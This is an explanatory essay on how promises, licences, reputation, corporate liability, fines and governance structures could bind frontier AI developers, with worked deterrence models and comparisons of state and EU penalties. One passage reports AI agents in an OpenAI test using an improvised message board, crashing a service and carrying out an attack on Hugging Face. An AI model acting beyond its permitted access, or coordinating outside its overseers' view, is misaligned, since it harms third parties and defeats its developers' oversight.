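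A licence to release frontier models would give a developer a power that other companies lacked, but only as long as it accepted the duties that came with the licence, such as admitting inspectors. If the regulator revoked the licence, the company would still have the same computers and staff, but releasing a frontier model would now be an offence.

People can accept a status without approving of it. Someone who despises the central bank still takes its banknotes because shops accept them. Similarly, a developer can resent a licensing office and still value its licence, as long as courts, customers and cloud providers recognise it. If none of them cared whether a company had one, the licence would be worth very little.

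### Why keep a promise that has become costly?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained how promises can bind people who do not care about each other. In his example, two farmers whose crops ripen a day apart would both gain if they harvested one field together today and the other tomorrow. But the farmer whose corn ripens later suspects that his neighbour will not return the favour, so neither helps and both lose part of the harvest.

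Hume argued that nothing in nature makes the words "I promise" binding. People developed a convention under which anyone who says them and then breaks the promise loses the trust of others. At first, people kept their promises out of self-interest. A moral feeling about promises developed later and strengthened the practice, but the practice could begin without it.

This works only if future trust is worth more than the gain from cheating today. Suppose a company can gain g once by breaking a promise, but then loses v in every later period because others deal with it less. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the company puts on the next period compared with the current one. The loss is worth δv for the next period, δ²v for the one after that, and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). The promise enforces itself if:

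g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company gains g = $10 million by cheating and then loses v = $2 million a quarter. It keeps its promise only if δ is at least 10/12, or about 0.83. At 0.9, the future loss is worth $18 million, so the company complies. At 0.7, the loss is worth about $4.7 million, less than half the gain from cheating.

A company's δ depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks the relationship is to continue. If a developer believes it is in a race with a 30% chance of ending each quarter, after which its reputation will stop mattering, its δ is at most 0.7, however patient its managers are. It will then break a promise that it would have kept if it had not expected the race to end soon. To make the promise hold again, somebody would have to raise the quarterly loss from $2 million to about $4.3 million or reduce the gain from cheating.

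Slow detection has a similar effect. At a δ of 0.85, the future losses in this example are worth $11.3 million, and the company complies. If others discover the breach one quarter later, the losses also begin a quarter later and are worth only $9.6 million, so the company cheats.

### The judge who could only keep a record

Hume's farmers are neighbours who deal with each other again. But a merchant who cheats a stranger may never see him again, and the next stranger may not know about the cheating. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how strangers could trade honestly without a state to enforce their contracts. The medieval fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, inspired their model.

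In the model, two merchants who trade honestly earn 1 each. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner loses money. If both cheat, they earn nothing, as if they had not traded. When everyone knows everyone else's history, later partners can punish a cheat even if he never meets his victim again. But if no pair meets twice and nobody knows what anyone has done before, every merchant cheats, because his conduct today cannot affect his later dealings.

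Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who cannot seize goods or imprison anyone. Before a trade, each merchant can pay the judge a fee to find out whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade, honestly or not. A victim can complain to the judge, at some cost, but only if he made that inquiry. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the judgment as unpaid and tells anyone who asks.

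No merchant will trade honestly with somebody who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who refuses to pay loses all his future profits. Checking a partner's record also protects other merchants, so each would prefer to save the fee and leave the checking to others. The rule about complaints discourages this, because a merchant who skips the check loses his right to complain and his partner can cheat him safely.

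The damages must cost the cheat at least as much as he gained and compensate the victim for the trouble of complaining. But if paying them would cost the cheat more than his future trade is worth, he will leave instead. The upper limit on damages is therefore δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ), where Q is the fee for an inquiry and 1 − Q is the profit left from an honest trade. This limit has the same form as the condition for keeping a promise.

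In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, an inquiry costs a third of a unit, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. A judgment of 6 cancels the cheat's extra profit and leaves the victim with 3, just enough to cover the complaint. Each future honest trade earns the cheat two-thirds of a unit after the inquiry. With a discount factor of 0.9, all his future trade is worth 9 times that, or 6, so he is just willing to pay the judgment. Because everyone can work this out, nobody cheats, and the merchants pay only for inquiries.

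New York's registry shows whether a company has filed, but unlike the judge's record, it doesn't show whether the company has an unresolved breach. A public list of unresolved breaches would be closer to the judge's record, especially if customers had to consult the list before bringing certain claims.

The model's historical accuracy is doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could fine or imprison traders and confiscate goods.

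Exclusion from the Champagne fairs was a real sanction, but the threat came from the count of Champagne. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way there in 1242–43, he warned that he would ban all of Piacenza's merchants unless the victims received compensation. The model shows that a record and a boycott could sustain honest trade, but it is poor evidence that they ever did so without government backing.

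### When people disagree about what counts as cheating

The judge in that model always knows who cheated, and everyone agrees on what cheating is, but frontier developers and their critics often don't. Gillian Hadfield, who helped to design two of the registry proposals, and the political scientist Barry Weingast have built a model for this situation. Their model, which Truth on the Market's *What is Law?* reviews, assumes neither a government that can punish people nor a natural taste for obeying rules. Hadfield and Weingast complain that other theories of the rule of law assume one or the other, and so assume what they should explain.

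Two buyers repeatedly pay the same seller in advance. Now and then the seller can save money by giving one of them worse service. He still profits from this if only one buyer stops buying for a period, but not if both do. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other. Each also has her own idea of what counts as bad service, which nobody else can observe, so the seller cannot predict what will anger her and the other buyer cannot tell whether her complaint is fair.

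In a simple model with one seller and two buyers, an institution publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable but cannot punish anyone. Both buyers stop buying for one period whenever it finds that the seller has wronged either of them, so the seller can predict what will cause a boycott. Each buyer also has a selfish reason to join a boycott over the other's complaint. If she stays out, the seller and the other buyer conclude that she no longer finds the system worth supporting. The threat of a boycott then collapses, and the seller can cheat her too.

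Each buyer again weighs a cost today against a gain in every later period. Suppose a purchase is worth $100 to her and costs $60, and an undeterred seller would make one purchase in five worthless. Her average profit is $20, which she loses if she boycotts. If the institution condemns half of the conduct she considers wrong, and the other buyer joins in, the system saves her $10 per period. At a δ of 0.9 those savings are worth $90, so she takes part, but at 0.6 they are worth only $15, which is less than the $20 a boycott costs her, so she doesn't.

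The institution therefore has to be general, stable, public and impartial, so that the buyers can tell whether it will protect them in future. But it needs to protect only the people whose participation makes the boycott work. If a third buyer is too poor to affect the seller, the other two can sustain a system that ignores wrongs done to her.

Most of the people a frontier model could kill are in that buyer's position. They buy little or nothing from the developer, so it would lose almost nothing if they boycotted it. Large customers might punish late deliveries and unexpected price rises effectively but ignore a developer's failure to test whether its model helps with biological weapons. This is a strong reason to have a public enforcer, such as an attorney general, who does not need to be a customer.

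### Who makes the officials comply?

All of these arrangements need people to run them honestly. Austin's theory does little to explain what would keep those at the top honest because, according to Pomona College, the law cannot bind the sovereign in his theory. Appointing a supervisor for every official doesn't solve the problem, since the supervisors would need supervising too.

Hart argues that the supervision ends in a shared practice. Ordinary people may obey the law for any reason, including fear, but officials must treat the rule of recognition as a common standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Nothing guarantees that officials will keep doing so. Foot makes a related point about the siege of Leningrad. Only the citizens' shared devotion to the city stood between them and the German army, but they were not troubled by the thought that it could have failed.

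Officials also have interests. Hume thought magistrates would enforce justice because they have no stake in most of the disputes before them. That is less true of an inspector under the FRONTIER Act, who would have only a handful of possible clients. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to ruin honest merchants' reputations unless they bribe him. They find that their system can survive some such threats, because the judge's business is valuable and he may want to protect his own reputation. In Champagne, merchants could take some disputes to princely, municipal or church courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave the courts a reason to be impartial.

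A frontier developer cannot choose a different Commerce Secretary, and the courts have only limited power to review his export controls. The fewer officials who have the authority to find that the Secretary has broken a rule, the more his position resembles that of a gunman whose orders are backed only by threats.

### Does law need legitimate authority?

Joseph Raz, a former student of Hart's, argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) and later books that every legal system claims legitimate authority. The gunman tells the clerk only what will happen if he refuses, while a court tells people that they ought to obey and that the law's decision replaces their own judgment about what to do. If Raz is right, an explanation that mentions only threats, statuses and interests leaves out part of what law is.

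Raz's account can still explain why companies comply, because he accepts that the claim to authority may be false. Under his test, the claim is true and an authority is legitimate over someone if following its instructions would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. The same authority can pass this test for some people and fail it for others. For example, Raz says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs.

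AI regulators have a weak claim to authority based on expertise, since developers usually know more about their models than officials do. A regulator has a better claim where it can see or do something that no single company can. An office that receives every developer's incident reports may spot a pattern that each of them would miss. A common limit on the pace of development might also serve all the developers better than setting their own pace separately. If a regulator can show these advantages, companies may be more willing to tell it things it could not discover alone.

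### Is it only compliance with the letter?

A company that complies out of fear or self-interest may do exactly what the rule requires and no more. Foot observes that law and etiquette require only that people do or refrain from certain things, whereas charity also depends on motive, so someone who gives money to win praise isn't charitable. For many duties the outward act is enough, as with an accurate incident report, which is just as useful to DIGIT if the company resented sending it.

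The objection is much more serious where a duty depends on judgment, as under a vaguely worded safety framework. If a developer must test for dangerous capabilities, its staff can choose tests they expect the model to pass. A more detailed rule would prevent some of this, but nobody can list in advance every test that a sincere engineer would think of.

Penalties can weaken the conviction they are meant to support. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the fine was dropped. One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers to be on time, but came to see lateness as something they could buy once there was a fine.

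The Haifa experiment suggests that a token fine, such as New York's $1,000 a day, could do harm if managers began to treat it as the price of not registering. It does not show that large penalties backfire, because the Haifa fine was too small to hurt. Even if a company cannot itself have convictions to lose, its engineers can, and much of the quality of a safety test depends on those engineers.

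### What each device relies on

A licence relies mainly on a status that officials can take away, so it can bind a developer that has no respect for the regulator, as long as courts and customers treat an unlicensed release as unlawful. A registry's own fines may be trivial, and its force depends on whether customers, insurers and officials act on what they find there, as the merchants in the model acted on unpaid judgments. A contract relies on people's legal power to make rules for themselves and on the value of dealing with each other again. Hart compares an obligation to a chain. In criminal law, officials hold the other end, but in civil law a private person may hold it and choose whether to enforce the obligation. The hospital holds it for the 72-hour clause and can waive that clause.

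## How does binding a company differ from binding a person?

A duty to report incidents or follow a safety framework is enforced against a company, which doesn't feel fear when threatened or shame when shunned, as a person might. But officials can read a company's correspondence, station an inspector in its offices and close it permanently, which they could hardly do to a person.

### How a company can owe anything

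In law, a company is a person separate from the people who own and run it. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords upheld this separation even for a bootmaker who held nearly all the shares in his company, so its unpaid suppliers could not make him pay its debts when it failed.

Since a company acts only through people, the law needs rules about whose acts count as the company's. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), American federal courts have used a broad rule under which a company commits a crime if an employee commits it in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

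Philosophers disagree about whether anything real lies behind the legal form. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold judgements and intentions that are not simply those of its members. Suppose a developer's policy allows it to release a model only if the model has passed its tests and the weights are secure. Three directors vote:

| | Passed its tests? | Weights secure? | Release? |
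|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. To be consistent, the board must overrule the majority on at least one question. If it votes on the two conditions and accepts the result, the company releases a model that two of its three directors wanted to hold back. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting method that treats all members alike and all questions alike will produce such contradictions for some combinations of opinions. A group that wants to keep its judgements consistent over time therefore needs procedures that sometimes depart from what its members think. A company that builds a safety rule into those procedures comes as close as it can to Hart's internal point of view.

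Manuel Velasquez argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that talk of a company's intentions is a figure of speech, and that only its members act. In the example, three people chose a voting rule and then voted, and a sceptic like Velasquez would say that nothing else happened. Blaming the company may also let those three escape blame.

A court does not have to settle what a company is. Hart suggested in a 1953 lecture that lawyers ask instead when the law attributes a duty to it. But List and Pettit are right that a company's decision procedure matters in practice. If the procedure produced a release that most directors opposed, replacing the directors may change nothing, and a regulator would do better to change the procedure.

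### What a company cannot lose

A court can't imprison a company, so it has to rely mostly on monetary penalties, and a company can pay only what it has. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of being caught is below 10%, even a fine of the full $10 million would not deter it. John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in his 1981 article "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick".

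A large fine also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as employees who lose their jobs. Coffee's solution was an "equity fine", under which the company issues new shares to a fund for victims. This reduces the value of everyone else's shares, including the managers', but leaves the company its cash for wages and repairs. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its November 2026 stock market listing price, so new shares equal to 1% of the existing ones would have been worth roughly $15 billion.

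Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much harm the company's models might do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives the offer price as $83 a share, so someone who bought 120 shares at that price risked $9,960.

A company can protect its own assets in the same way, by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The defendant was a shareholder in ten companies, each of which owned one or two taxis and carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that the companies' small assets and insurance were not enough reason to make him pay. A developer could have one subsidiary operate its riskiest model and another own the data centres. Courts do sometimes make a parent company pay, for example when it has used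 the subsidiary to commit fraud, but rarely just because the subsidiary has few assets.

### When the harm exceeds the assets

Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a safeguard costs c and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from p to q. The disaster would do harm h, and the company has assets A. The safeguard is worth buying for society if (p − q)h is greater than c. A company that must pay for any harm it causes buys the safeguard only if:

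(p − q) × min(h, A) > c

Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would cut its annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million a year in expected losses. The developer would need at least $40 billion in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

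Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care pays nothing after an accident. Buying the safeguard then removes the whole 1% risk of having to pay, instead of half of it, so assets of $20 billion are enough to make it worth buying. A developer could not escape liability by showing that its competitors also lack the safeguard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs did without one.

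The largest developers can now pay for disasters of this size. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed. (An S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.) He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims of a catastrophe might have to split what remained with its suppliers. Its shares would also be worth far less after a catastrophe.

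No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. Kierans and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get some money quickly but doesn't limit the harm. For harm on this scale, the threat of damages is a poor substitute for rules that apply beforehand, such as a licence or a compulsory inspection.

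### Who knew, and who promised?

Unlike a person's knowledge, a company's may be split between employees, with one seeing an event and another understanding why it matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes such a case at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. One team noticed as early as May that AI agents were using an improvised message board, but did not understand why it mattered. When the agents crashed the service, staff rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the July attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

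New York's 72-hour deadline can start when a developer learns certain facts. Courts normally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs, but the relevant facts may be spread across several employees, with none of them knowing enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have resisted this, particularly for offences that require a wrongful intention, so a company whose departments rarely share information may still have a defence.

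Managers also leave. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". A successor could drop that policy immediately. Even under Amodei, it is hard to tell how much the company promised, because Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as ruling out most slowing down unless the whole industry joins in. The later plan for a 14-day wait is an exception. A contract that Amodei signs for the company, or a statutory duty on it, would still bind the company under every later chief executive.

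### What officials can do only to a company

A large company can hardly operate without emails, minutes and logs, and withholding these from investigators is harder than staying silent is for a person. The US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies have no such right. Officials who know what to ask for can therefore obtain a developer's test results, even if these prove a violation.

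Authorities can also place a monitor inside a company. In 2012 the bank HSBC, which had failed to stop money laundering, avoided prosecution by paying $1.9 billion and accepting an independent monitor for five years. The monitor could examine the bank's systems and question its staff. The public learned much less, because an appeals court ruled in 2017 that the monitor's report could stay secret.

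Governments can bar a company from public contracts or from a whole market, and in extreme cases a court can dissolve it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows why prosecutors hesitate to go that far. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and it had to stop auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then nearly all of the firm's 28,000 American employees had left.

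Dissolving the company would also be a strange remedy for a dangerous model. The weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, and whoever wound it up would normally have to sell them to pay its creditors. Unless the court ordered the weights destroyed or restricted who could buy them, the model could end up with an owner that had made no safety promises.

### Directors may not break the law for profit

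In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if the company gains. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel had argued in 1982 that managers should violate some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the penalty is the price the law has set. Judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), where shareholders claimed that the coal company's leaders had treated safety violations as a cost of business before the 2010 mine explosion.

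The *Caremark* decision (1996) concerns directors who claim not to have known about violations at their company. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings violations to their attention. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, which shareholders rarely prove. But after the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for having no real system to monitor aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

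These duties make a small fine a stronger deterrent than its amount suggests. Directors of a Delaware company would breach their own duty if they knowingly voted to leave it unregistered in New York and pay the fine, even if the state could collect only $1,000 a day and paying made financial sense. The company's lawyers would have to tell them so, and the pressure to comply would therefore begin inside the company, before any official got involved.

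Delaware directors may choose to break a contract if paying damages would cost the company less than performing it. A board could therefore lawfully give hospitals late incident reports and compensate them, but it could not lawfully choose to break the state's 72-hour rule.

A developer can also exclude a promise from the directors' duty by not making it legally binding. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. The coalition considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework and notes that it omits the commitment to halt development at the Critical level. A director who voted to ignore that commitment would break the company's promise, but probably wouldn't violate SB 53's requirement that the company follow its framework.

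Where the duty applies, shareholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. If skipping a safety test was profitable and harmed nobody, there may be no loss to recover. Selling the company can also end the case. Massey's shareholders lost their right to pursue the claim when Alpha Natural Resources bought the company.

### Punish the firm, its managers or both?

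A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell asked in a 1993 article whether the state needs to punish employees when it makes the company pay for the harm they cause. If the company can pay in full, it has every reason to discipline careless staff. But it can only dismiss them and withhold money. Suppose a manager will get a $3 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and his employer can take at most $2 million from him if he fakes a test. He comes out ahead even if he is certain to be caught. The state can add a personal fine or a prison sentence, which no employer can impose.

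Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman identified a different weakness in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). A company that monitors its staff prevents some violations but uncovers others, for which it can then be fined, so monitoring can raise its expected fines. Suppose that without monitoring there is a 10% chance of a violation, the state detects one violation in five, and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is $200,000. If monitoring cuts the chance of a violation to 6%, but the state detects half of violations because the company has found the evidence, the expected fine rises to $300,000.

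Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high standard penalty and a much lower one for companies that monitor, report what they find and cooperate. In the example, a reduced fine of $5 million would bring the expected fines for a company that monitors down to $150,000, leaving $50,000 to pay for the monitoring itself. The discount has to depend on real monitoring, or companies will qualify for it by producing paperwork alone.

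A fine on the company is usually enough if the company can pay for the harm and control the people responsible. Personal penalties are more important if the company can't pay, if a manager can gain more than the company can take back, or if those in charge may leave before anyone discovers the breach.

Massey illustrates the last of these. Its new owner, Alpha, agreed to pay $209 million over the explosion, although Alpha had not run the mine at the time. That agreement did not penalise Don Blankenship, who had been in charge of Massey as chief executive and had retired before the sale. A jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety rules, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

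The civil penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers, not to their managers. Lawmakers could add personal liability, but it might fall on the safety engineer who signed a report rather than the executive who set the deadline. British banks must name the senior manager responsible for each main area of their business. If a developer did the same for testing, security and incident reporting, an executive would find it harder to blame a subordinate.

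### Statutes that allow for company structure

New York's law counts affiliates' revenue, so a group can't escape the duties of a large developer by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But counting revenue together doesn't make the affiliates pay each other's fines. If the subsidiary that breaks the rule has no assets, the state may have trouble collecting, as the pedestrian hit by the taxi did.

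The list of owners in New York's disclosure statement helps officials see who owns such a subsidiary, although it doesn't make those owners liable. The requirement to renew the statement when a frontier model changes owners covers sales, including those by bankrupt developers. A buyer that is itself a large developer must file in its own name and can't rely on the previous owner's filing. Whistleblower protection helps when knowledge is scattered across a company, because an employee who sees that managers have missed or buried a warning can report it outside the company.

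### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Some frontier developers have also tried to bind themselves through their legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

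This duty leaves the board much freedom. The board generally meets it by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a first-day closing price of just over $97, at which a suit would require about 20,600 shares.

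OpenAI's for-profit company has the same legal form but a stricter rule. Under its agreements with the two attorneys general, its directors may consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide on safety and security. In an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt still considers the form a poor fit, because Delaware designed it for businesses that add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with a public purpose and used the form to legitimise profit.

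Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust, explains that it would gain the power over time to elect a majority of the board. The trust remained in place when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A special share lets the trust elect and remove most of the directors. The share brings the trustees no income, so they have no financial reason to favour a risky release. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they choose could.

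The founders also have a special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters and in the election of the remaining directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors directly and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If they do control it, the trust needs their cooperation to fill the seat that gives it a majority.

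Shareholders may also be able to remove the trust. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object to letting self-appointed guardians decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. The only earlier example they found was at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and they consider it a failure. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a "kill switch" at Anthropic that would let a supermajority of shareholders end the trust and remove its directors. They wrote in May, before the listing. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The exact conditions were hard to check because the trust agreement was not public, as loops (2026) noted that month in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

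Fried and Reiter expect the switch to deter the trustees from doing too much. This is an advantage for investors, but it also makes the trust less able to stop a dangerous release when the founders disagree with it. The listing did not give public investors control, because they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic also warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, so they have weaker grounds for complaint if it does.

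Control will shift again as the founders leave. The news site Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company buys back their special share for nothing 450 days later. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so hostile investors could not replace all the ordinary directors in one year.

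There is some evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified during the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff dedicated to helping the committee, whose members are part-time directors.

### Employees as a check

Frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs, which gives those researchers unusual influence. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Management could still reverse the policy the employees had won, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

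Employees don't always side with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the clearest use so far of a mission board's power over a frontier developer. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and their pressure forced his reinstatement within five days. Many of them held stakes whose value depended on the company's growth, and a planned share sale was at risk.

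Resigning also cuts a critic off from information about what the company is doing. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the press reported on it. A right to report concerns while still employed, with protection against dismissal, is therefore more useful than resigning, particularly if safety staff have written authority to record an objection before a model is released.

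Anthropic has given its employees a separate class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. Employees' informal power may shrink, though, because a threat to resign matters less when an AI system can do the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that developers are trying to automate much of their own research.

### Regulating the company instead of each model

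Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies based on the characteristics of the company, not on whether one of its models passes a technical threshold. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

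Part of their case is that training compute has become a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used far less than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also improve when they get more computing power to work through a question after training, which a training threshold doesn't measure. States might also disagree about whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data, so one model could fall under the law in New York but not in California.

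A law that covered only models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, a problem that a law based on a spending threshold avoids.

Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a research secret, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its safety committee. It might own one model that can act independently and another that knows how to make a pathogen, neither of which is very dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, whose products can become unsafe overnight if the bank's processes fail. By contrast, what a drugmaker does later doesn't normally change a drug that has already left the factory.

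Like New York's revenue threshold, a spending threshold of $1 billion would miss small firms that modify published models. It would also miss a company that found a much cheaper way to train models. Companies could dispute which expenses count as AI research, or shift expenses to a partner, so the rule would have to cover related firms. An accountant could settle these disputes more easily than questions about training runs.

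Regulating the company also leaves open what the company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties could still concern particular models, and that a model-based trigger could bring a company's other activities under supervision. New York already combines model-based and company-based regulation, since its computing threshold applies to models but its framework duty extends to a large developer's security and internal use of them.

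## Are the penalties large enough to change a developer's decision?

Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law because the fine costs less than complying, but outsiders will often struggle to prove what the directors knew. The penalties therefore also have to work on a company that treats a fine as one more expense. Such a company complies with a rule if:

c < p(F + L)

Here c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that somebody catches the company and imposes a sanction, F is the fine, and L is everything else the company would lose, such as sales or access to a market.

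Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a tenth of it from one model, and a safety test promised in its framework would delay that model by a week. The delay would cost about $77 million. If the only penalty for skipping the test were a $1 million fine, the company would gain about $76 million by skipping it, even if the state were certain to catch it.

The real p is well below 1, because someone must discover the breach and an official must then act on it. If outsiders discover half of such breaches and an attorney general acts on a fifth of those, p is 10%, and F + L would have to exceed $770 million. The formula slightly understates the deterrent, since customers may leave as soon as they hear of a breach, before an official acts.

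Nobody has measured p for AI developers, but Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They based this on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. A skipped safety test is probably harder to find than a false account, because most developers have no outside auditor checking their tests. Even if p were one third, F + L would have to exceed $230 million in the example.

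### The maximum fines

The three state laws have very similar penalty clauses, except that California's (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) has no higher limit for repeat offenders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also makes missing an audit a violation, so a company that expected its first audit to cost more than $1 million could save money by skipping it.

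Under *Article 101*, the European Commission sets the fine itself, but it must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model.

| Law | Breach | Maximum fine | Equivalent revenue at $40 billion a year |
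|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Not registering, or not correcting false information | $1,000 a day | Less than a second for each day |
| New York | Missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
| California | The same, without a duty to register | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
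| Illinois | Not registering, or not correcting false information | $1,000 a day | Less than a second for each day |
| Illinois | The same as New York's other breaches, plus a missed audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
| European Union | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or obstructing the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

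The last column uses OpenAI's reported run rate in August 2026, which was over $40 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and this figure is unaudited. In late September, Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that the run rate was near $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million every seven and a half minutes.

Legislators in California and New York had considered larger fines. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's act also allowed up to $10 million for a first violation before it was amended, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. At its August rate, OpenAI would earn enough to cover even a $10 million fine in just over two hours.

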